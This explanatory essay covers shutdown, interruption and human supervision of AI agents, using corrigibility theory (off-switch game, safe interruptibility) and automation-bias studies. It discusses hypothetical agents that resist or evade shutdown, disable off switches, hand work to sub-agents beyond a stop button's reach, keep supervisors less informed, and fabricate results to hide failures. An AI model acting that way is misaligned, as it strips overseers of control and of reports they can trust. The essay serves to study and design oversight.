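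These times measure the first response, which may come before the driver has understood the traffic. In a simulator study by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers got either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds made faster but generally worse decisions. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers' steering took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise after they took over. At 110 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 83 metres in 2.72 seconds and more than a kilometre in 35.

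If the clinic manager takes over a half-changed database, she first has to find out what several agents have done to it, and she may have to wait for the contractor who has the password. A driver taking over a car already knows the task and can see the road. However, the manager can often pause software, while the driver can't safely stop in the fast lane, so the manager should pause the agents before she tries to understand what they were doing.

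### Knight Capital and the five-second pause

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty program. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in an October 2013 order. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. On that server, incoming orders activated an old function that Knight had stopped using years earlier. The function could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. The program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight lost over $460 million.

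One of the staff's interventions during those 45 minutes made things worse. Suspecting the new code, they removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, and the old function then started on those servers too. Disconnecting all eight servers from the market would have required no diagnosis. Before trading opened, Knight's computers had sent 97 internal emails mentioning the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. No software enforced the $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares.

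During the crash of 6 May 2010, an automatic stop worked within seconds. According to the joint report of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the E-Mini, a widely traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had fallen by more than 5% in under five minutes. High-speed trading firms had passed more than 27,000 contracts back and forth among themselves in 14 seconds. At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds to prevent a cascade of further falls. Selling pressure eased during the pause and more buyers appeared. Prices then steadied and soon began to recover.

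A single episode cannot show how far prices would have fallen without the pause. The pause also covered only one market, and many individual shares went on falling afterwards. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier. They could do this because they had complete records and rules for clearly erroneous trades.

People at the exchange had decided beforehand what size of fall should trigger a halt, and the software applied their decision at the speed of the market, so nobody had to understand the crash within five seconds. Knight also had a limit, but it relied on people to enforce it while they watched a program that made 1,500 trades a second.

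The same reasoning applies to slower systems. If agents take harmful actions at a rate *v*, the number completed before a stop takes effect is

*N* = *v* × (*t*ₙ + *t*_d + *t*ₛ)

where the three times are how long a person needs to notice the problem, how long to decide, and how long the stop takes to work. Suppose the clinic's agents send 5 wrong texts a second, and the manager needs 60 seconds to notice, 10 to decide and 20 to stop them. By then, 450 patients have received a text. If she decides twice as fast, the number falls only to 425. If the software allows only one text every ten seconds, it falls to 9.

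With that limit, sending 500 reminders takes about 83 minutes, which hardly matters for appointments the next day. The same limit would be far too slow for an agent that answers patients while they wait, so that agent would need a different safeguard, such as a restriction on what it can say or change.

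## Why an agent would accept being stopped

A stop button protects the clinic's patients only if the agents don't keep the manager from pressing it or find a way around it. An agent could have a reason to do both even without a survival instinct. Suppose the orchestrator's only goal is to send every reminder by six o'clock. If the manager stops it at five, the goal fails, so a plan that keeps her from stopping it scores higher. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument applies to almost any goal, because few goals are easier to reach after a shutdown.

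Soares and colleagues introduced the problem of corrigibility in 2015. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) summarises their definition of a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and tends to repair safety measures that break.

An agent that wants to be stopped is also a problem. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when doing so leaves them worse off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the requirement that agents not try to cause the press, because an agent whose actions would lead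 to a catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to shut it down.

These arguments concern idealised agents and do not show how often current models resist being stopped.

### The off-switch game

An agent may have a reason to keep its off switch working if it is unsure what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, show this with a model of one agent and one person. The agent's goal is to benefit the person, but it does not know exactly what she values. It is considering an action whose value to her is *U*, which may be negative, and it has three options:

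- Act at once and bypass her, which yields *U*.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Propose the action and wait. She then either allows it, which yields *U*, or switches the agent off, which yields 0.

The person knows *U*. The agent has only probabilities for its possible values, and these are all that "belief" means here. A person who judges perfectly allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so waiting yields the larger of *U* and 0 in every case. On average it is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. If the agent decides alone, it has to make the same choice whatever *U* turns out to be, and the better of its two choices is worth max(E[*U*], 0). Waiting is never worse:

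E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

This holds because max(*U*, 0) is never below *U* or 0, so its average cannot be below E[*U*] or 0. If the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better.

Suppose the clinic's agent believes that sending a batch of reminders is worth +10 points with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Sending the batch has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for a manager who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. This is 4 points more than sending the batch without her, because she prevents a loss of 10 in 40% of cases. Even an agent that is 99% sure the batch is good does slightly better by waiting, with 9.9 points against 9.8.

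The agent's own goal therefore gives it a reason to accept being stopped. A perfect judge stops the agent only when its action would have harmed the person it is meant to benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch that goes off at random to lightning. If such a switch went off in half of all cases, waiting would be worth only half of 2 points, or 1 point, and the agent would do better to disable the switch.

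### When the person makes mistakes

Real supervisors are not perfect judges. Suppose the manager makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, whether the batch is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

Waiting is worth more than the 2 points from acting as long as *e* is below 0.4. If the agent's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, acting is worth 8 and waiting 9 − 10*e*, so the limit falls to 0.1. A more confident agent tolerates less human error. In both examples the limit equals the agent's estimated chance of being wrong, so the agent defers only to someone it expects to make fewer mistakes than it would alone.

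An agent that gives serious harm its proper weight will also let a less reliable person stop it. If a bad batch is worth −30 instead of −10, the confident agent gets 6 points from acting and 9 − 12*e* from waiting, so it defers as long as *e* is below 0.25.

A constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, and set the probability that the person allows an action at

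1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*))

where a larger *β* means a less reliable person. With *β* = 5, she allows an action worth +10 about 88% of the time and one worth +1 about 55% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

An agent can be right to refuse to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But an agent that overrates its own judgement, or underrates its manager's, will refuse to defer to her too. If she is overloaded and starts approving and rejecting carelessly, then by the same reasoning even an agent that correctly judges its own reliability and hers has a reason to bypass her.

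In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty strengthened an agent's incentive to wait, but beyond a certain point it made the agent less useful. Designers therefore cannot solve the problem by making agents as uncertain as possible. The agent created the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the agent had more actions to choose from.

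The game also assumes that asking carries no penalty. The agent with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 gains only 1 point from consulting even a perfect judge, so it would not ask if the interruption lost it more than that. The game also gives the agent no other way to learn about the person's wishes. If it had one, it might disable the switch, gather the information itself and then decide, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that studied the clinic's records until its confidence rose from 0.6 to 0.9 would tolerate only a quarter as much error from the manager as before.

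*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more reasons why an agent might not defer. The agent might not value learning, or it might value learning but be unsure that it would learn the person's actual preferences.

### An agent with a faulty objective

An agent can be uncertain about the wrong things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when programmers make a mistake in the objective itself. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models to which the off-switch game belongs.)

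In his example, a safe action is worth 1 point, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on a preference that only the person knows. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, so the agent adds 52 points where it should subtract them. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are higher than 1, so nothing the agent learns about her preference can change its choice, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. The 50-point loss occurs in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. No outcome is worth more than 2 points to the person, so she would do better not to use the agent.

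Carey then tries several repairs:

- **A fixed rule.** The programmers make the agent shut down whenever the person orders it. She can now order the safe action and stop an agent that disobeys, which is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the agent can reach its goal by a route on which the button does not work, a faulty agent takes that route.
- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty agent now obeys, but a working agent also prefers shutdown to doing its job.
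- **Exact compensation.** The agent receives as much for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. It then has no strong reason to avoid the button, but a trivial gain is enough to tip the balance, such as being able to use the button's hardware for something else.

The same weakness affects delegation. One of Carey's conditions for corrigibility is that an agent should create sub-agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. An orchestrator compensated exactly for being shut down could still gain slightly by passing its work to a sub-agent that the manager's button does not stop.

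This is consistent with the original theorem, which assumes that the agent's beliefs about the objective are correct. Carey argues that people need a shutdown button most when such assumptions have failed. An agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is computationally intractable. He proposes a small, simple shutdown module that can override the agent and whose code programmers could ideally verify. The agent must also have no incentive to remove the module, even if the rest of its design contains errors. He considers this feasible but does not provide a design. A stop command that bypasses the model, like OpenClaw's, provides only the override.

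### An agent that knows more than the person

The orchestrator has read all the code and messages, while the manager has seen a summary. But she knows things the orchestrator does not, such as which families share a phone. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the game so that each side may have private information. It still assumes that both sides want the same outcome and that the person reasons perfectly.

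In the paper's main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant gets a program from another agent and checks which version it is written for, and only the assistant knows the result. All four combinations of computer version and program version are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

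| Value of running the program | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses, while a person with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and agrees. The average over all four combinations is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs legacy programs without asking and asks only about modern ones, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The gain comes from running legacy programs on version 1.0, which the person would have refused because she could not rule out a modern program. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational.

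The agent can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Otherwise, giving the person more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three operating-system versions, if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask before running a program. If she sees the full number, it should ask about only one type of program and run the other without asking. A question then tells her which type of program it concerns, which she needs to know to block the one disastrous combination. The average value rises from 1 to 4/3, and the person makes fewer of the decisions.

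Letting the agent send short messages can also make it defer less. A best policy in which the agent always defers is guaranteed to exist only if it can pass on everything it has observed. Full reporting would not help the clinic much, because the model leaves out the time it takes to read and the manager cannot read everything her agents write.

Garber and colleagues argue that a policy that gives the person the highest value can still be a concern, because the formula for value may leave out part of what she wants, possibly including her wish to keep control. They also consider a person who draws no conclusions from the fact that the agent has asked. More information can make the outcome worse for her, so an agent could have an incentive to keep her less informed. They leave open how often such situations arise outside constructed examples.

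A second agent complicates the incentives further. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies games in which each of two agents can either act or ask the person to choose for it. The paper calls a game corrigible if its only equilibrium is for both agents to ask. In an equilibrium, neither agent gains by changing only its own choice. When each agent has a best action whatever the other does, both ask over a range of beliefs about the task and the person's reliability. In some cases where the agents were unsure whether their interests conflicted, as they do in rock-paper-scissors, an agent became more inclined to ask as the person became less reliable, the reverse of the result for a single agent.

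### Deference without uncertainty

Other proposals do not rely on the agent's doubts about its goal. Thornley suggests agents that have no preference between histories of different lengths, and so have no reason to give anything up to postpone a shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that this can make an agent perform worse, and that it does not ensure corrigibility, because an agent with even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command treats its survival as certain. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utility functions is enough for corrigibility in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) calls this approach lexicographic, meaning that the agent ranks its aims and never trades a higher one for a lower one.

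Developers could also train deference directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits the researcher Paul Christiano with the idea that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown plausibly makes corrigibility a stable result of training. This approach is the closest to how developers shape language models, but it has no theorem like the one for the off-switch game.

### Learning to avoid interruptions

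An agent that learns by trial and error may come to avoid interruptions even if nobody gave it a reason to resist them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in to protect it, so the robot gets nothing. If the robot looks only one step ahead, outdoor work now brings 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay inside even though the outdoor job is more important.

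Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do. Such an agent learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as temporarily overriding the agent's choice of action, not as part of the task. Whether interruptions still change what the agent eventually learns to do depends on its learning rule.

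Two common rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep an estimate *Q* of the long-term reward for each action in each state. After each step, they move the estimate for the action just taken towards a target:

- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)
- Sarsa: *r* + *γ* × *Q*(*s*′, *a*ₙₑₓₜ)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new state, and *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action *a*′ available in the new state, whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next. When the person stops the robot outside, Q-learning still values being outside at 1, because the robot could have carried a box. Sarsa counts the forced stop as 0, so its estimate drifts towards 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They make Sarsa safely interruptible by replacing the forced action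 in its update with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

The proof requires the agent to sometimes ignore the button early on, because if people stopped it every time it reached a certain place, it would never learn what it could do there. The chance of ignoring a press falls towards zero, but under one schedule that satisfies the proof, an agent could still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps.

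Unlike the agent in the off-switch game, which learns from a stop that its action was bad, a safely interruptible agent is designed to learn nothing from a stop, because Orseau and Armstrong assume that the rewards are already correct and the interruption is external to the task. If the manager stops such an agent because its texts reveal diagnoses, the agent will send the same texts again unless someone also corrects its goal.

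### Learning from another agent's interruptions

Making each agent safely interruptible does not make a group safe. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam's in front of Bob's. The cars earn rewards for speed and a small penalty for driving too close together. Adam sometimes takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he does not dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car learns to follow closely, because the penalty is smaller than the reward it loses when Adam brakes. Adam's brakes still work, but he is afraid to use them when he sees snow on the road. Bob never interrupts his own car, so it learns this entirely from Adam's interruptions.

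Interrupting one agent can change what another learns to do if the agents are independent learners, which record the results of their own actions but not what the others did. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. Suppose agent B, left alone, chooses 0 in 80% of rounds. Agent A learns that choosing 0 earns 0.8 points on average, so it chooses 0. If people interrupt B in half of the rounds and force it to choose 1, A earns an average of 0.4 points for choosing 0 and 0.6 for choosing 1. A switches to 1, although nobody has interrupted A.

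Joint-action learners avoid this problem because they record what every agent did. For them, the pair 0 and 0 earns a point and the pair 0 and 1 earns nothing, however often people interrupt. But the records grow quickly with the number of agents. With ten agents and two actions each, an agent needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries for every state instead of two.

For independent learners, El Mhamdi and colleagues propose signalling to every agent after each step whether any agent was interrupted. The agents then leave the interrupted steps out of their learning. Agent A again sees B choose 0 in 80% of the remaining rounds, and Bob's car no longer learns that following closely prevents braking. This method can discard a lot of data, because one interruption removes the step for the whole group. If people interrupt each of ten agents independently in 5% of steps, only about 60% of the steps (0.95¹⁰) remain.

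The software must also be selective about which steps it deletes, because if it removed every step that led to a bad result, the agents would learn that this result never happens. The proof avoids this problem because interruptions in its model depend on the situation before the agents act, not on the outcome. The proof also assumes that agents can observe the full state of their surroundings and keep their estimates in tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to later work.

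The proof therefore does not cover the clinic's language-model agents, but they could learn from each other's interruptions through shared notes. If the orchestrator records that questions about wording lead to long pauses, agents in later runs may stop asking such questions. The software could delete all notes about interruptions, but the agents would then lose the manager's reasons for stepping in, which they need in order to avoid repeating the mistake.

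## Why human supervisors miss errors

Even agents that always obey a stop command will carry on with a mistake if the clinic manager doesn't notice it. She may miss it because she has too many agents to watch, but people also miss errors when they supervise a single reliable machine and have plenty of time. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation itself causes much of this problem. Her examples came mainly from chemical plants, power stations and aircraft.

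### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge describes a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and wants to automate the job. The designer can automate only the tasks he knows how to specify, so the operator keeps the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection. Usually she has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. At that point something is probably wrong with the process, so she needs more skill than usual, but the machine now does the everyday work that would have kept her in practice.

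When physical skills go unused, timing and fine control fade first. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only watched for a year may perform like an inexperienced operator again. When the readings swing, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she misjudged her last action. Her knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that the next generation would lack their skills.

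The operator also needs to understand the current state of the process, which takes time. Some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making the operator write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, she has no good standard by which to check them and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

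Operators of the most successful automation may need the most training, because they get the least practice. At the clinic, a receptionist who enters every booking herself will soon notice that two doctors share a room on Thursdays. After agents have handled the bookings for two years, she may approve a clash that she would previously have spotted immediately.

Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies and did not test the whole argument. Later experiments examine four of the mechanisms behind it more closely: automation bias, complacency, loss of situation awareness and loss of skill.

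### Automation bias

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice even though other information contradicts it or they could easily have checked it. The best-known test is *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Skitka also describes the test in *Automation*, a report for NASA.

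Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button at points along the route, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. In 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction in another six.

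| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Participants with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, compared with 3% for those without it, and followed 65% of its wrong instructions. On average they thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so they did not trust it blindly. Participants who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the route made more errors of both kinds.

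These were students with nothing at stake, but professionals can make the same mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire they could check. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

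Language models have the same effect on doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. This group scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the doctors given unaltered advice. All the doctors had at least 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The trial was small, and it compared bad advice with good advice, so it does not show how the doctors would have done without any advice.

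### Complacency

A person with other work to do may stop checking a machine that seldom fails. Researchers call this complacency. It concerns where people direct their attention, while automation bias also affects people who look at the evidence and then discount it.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested complacency in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. When the system missed a fault, they had to step in. Participants detected 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed the same, and 82% when it switched between high and low every ten minutes. When they had only the gauges to watch, they detected nearly all the failures in both conditions.

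The clinic manager always has other work, and she has little reason to check an agent with a steady record. Checking it less often may be sensible. The psychologist Neville Moray argued that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even someone who divides her attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. To prove complacency, researchers have to show that she checked the machine less often than its failure rate justified.

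People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they look directly at the material. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to airport baggage screening. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the manager's agents improve until only one message in a hundred is wrong, she may therefore overlook a larger share of the remaining errors.

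### Loss of situation awareness

A supervisor can pay attention and still not understand what is going on. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. They compared five arrangements: the person worked manually, the program gave advice, it acted with the person's consent, it acted unless the person vetoed its choice, or it was fully automated. Then the program failed, and participants had to decide alone.

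Participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed. Participants under full automation could still report the facts on the screen, but they understood less well what the facts meant. The researchers concluded that this was most likely because participants were reading the answer instead of working it out. Participants who kept more control over decisions lost less awareness.

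This explains why a good summary may not prepare the manager to take over. She can know that the database agent has finished and the booking page has an error without seeing how the first event caused the second. Bainbridge similarly suspected that an operator may learn little about a process if the display presents information so well that she never has to think about it.

### Loss of skill

Loss of skill persists after people stop using the machine. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* looked for this loss at four centres in Poland that had begun to use AI in colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen. The study measured the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

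The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the number of examinations per day. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, so the doctors may have kept their ability but searched less actively because they had become used to the AI's markers. The result for patients would be the same, but the habit of searching actively may be easier to restore than a lost skill.

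Skills also differ in how fast they fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. They could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, but had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Supervising software agents is almost entirely mental work.

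### Where more automation begins to do harm

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to find out how these effects grow with the degree of automation. A system counts as more automated if it takes over later stages of the work or does more within a stage. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed.

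The harm became most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. At the clinic, an agent crosses this boundary when it goes from listing patients with clashing appointments to deciding which appointment to move. Onnasch and colleagues found this pattern across experiments but did not test the boundary directly. It is still bad news for supervisors of AI agents, because people use agents to select actions.

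Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they believe differ from simple systems in kind, not just in degree. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they did not find the expected trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator. Such operators train constantly and work in teams. The clinic manager has neither advantage, so she may be more like the laboratory volunteers.

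The tradeoff depends on how often the automation fails and how much harm a failure does. In the student experiment, the aid raised correct responses from 82% to 94% when it worked. The averages imply that it lowered them from 99% to 47% in the 12 events it got wrong. If every error does equal harm, the aid helps overall if it fails in fewer than about one event in five. If an error during a failure does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the limit is about one in 42. The exact figures apply only to that simulator, but they show why an aid can improve average results and still be a poor choice where a rare error is disastrous.

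### From autopilots to AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper based on existing research and reports no new experiment. It points out that an agent's user has to pursue her own goal, approve actions, check results and foresee consequences at the same time, often from a long and fast-changing record. It cites a 2026 study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers took shortcuts with coding agents, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

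Mitchell and colleagues go beyond Bainbridge by suggesting that careless approval could reinforce itself. A valve controller in a chemical plant doesn't learn from the operator's approval, but developers often use approvals and ratings to train language models. A tired supervisor approves confident, easily skimmed summaries. If developers count these approvals as success, training may produce more such summaries, which make careless approval even easier. Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that measured the whole loop, but there is evidence for parts of it, such as users' preference for models that agree with them.

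Agents can also hide their own failures. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can camouflage a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but language-model agents often don't. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that could not complete a task gave unsupported results, used sources other than those requested, or fabricated files. An agent that cannot open the clinic's calendar might fill in plausible opening hours, and the manager would see a finished page with no sign of the failure.

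Some people expect users to adapt to agents, as they learned when to trust search engines. The paper responds that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as the plan unfolds. The difference is real, but evidence that agents themselves make people worse at supervising is still limited. Much of it comes from self-reports or from other tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The older experiments on automation provide stronger support.

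### Which remedies work

Hollnagel and Dekker argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024) that the usual solutions, including training, procedures and better design, can have ironic effects of their own. In an example Bainbridge had already given, companies train operators to follow written procedures and then rely on the operators' intelligence when the procedures don't fit.

In a second experiment by Skitka, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Telling them that they must verify the aid's instructions did not reduce errors significantly, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction. Participants who were taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but they did not make fewer omission errors. Once the manager knows the risk, she can double-check a message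 in front of her, but knowing about omission errors isn't enough for her to know where to look when no agent has reported anything.

Pairs did no better than individuals at noticing unannounced events. Participants missed 31% of these events on average, so if two people had watched independently and each missed 31%, both would have missed only about 10%. The second person in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, which left less attention for the gauges, but a colleague with other work to do would be in a similar position.

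**Explanations.** An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Explanations are more useful when they make answers easy to check. In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), people relied less on wrong answers when the task was hard and the explanation let them verify the answer quickly. For the clinic, showing the exact message beside the list of permitted fields is therefore a better explanation than "this message follows the privacy policy".

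**Forced delay and deciding first.** Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to wait for its advice, some had to decide first and could then change their answer, and some saw the advice only if they asked for it. Taken together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than simply showing an explanation did, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction may remove an effective safeguard.

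**Planted errors.** Airport software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues propose similar tests for people who supervise agents, with a break or retraining for those who miss too many. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Supervisors should therefore learn immediately that an error was planted. The tests measure attention only roughly. A supervisor who catches 16 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere between 58% and 92%. The tests may also improve attention. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2007), people missed fewer rare targets after a short burst of searching in which targets were frequent and they received feedback.

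Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that people who had seen an automated aid give a wrong diagnosis in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been told it could fail. Even those who had seen it fail did not check everything they should have.

Helton and Russell (2015) found in *Rest Is Best* that interrupting a long monitoring task with complete rest restored performance better than interrupting it with another task. A manager who switches from one agent's log to another's may therefore recover less than one who takes a break. Alternating between supervising and doing the work is more promising. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people who did the monitored task by hand for ten minutes in the middle of a session were better at detecting the automation's failures afterwards.

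**Practice without the system.** Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or a simulator where that is impractical. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted operators to practise general problem-solving strategies. The 1996 experiment supports manual work as a way to restore attention, but it lasted only hours, so it cannot show that practice preserves expertise over years. At the clinic, the receptionist could handle all bookings herself one morning a week, which would also test whether she can still do so without the system.

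Nobody has yet shown that any of these remedies keeps people effective over months of supervising language-model agents. Instructions to be careful have the weakest record, while the best-supported remedies require the supervisor to do something, such as form her own judgement, detect known errors or perform the task.

### Rejecting good advice

A supervisor who has learned to distrust a machine may reject its correct answers. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people bet on forecasts by either a statistical model or a human. People who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

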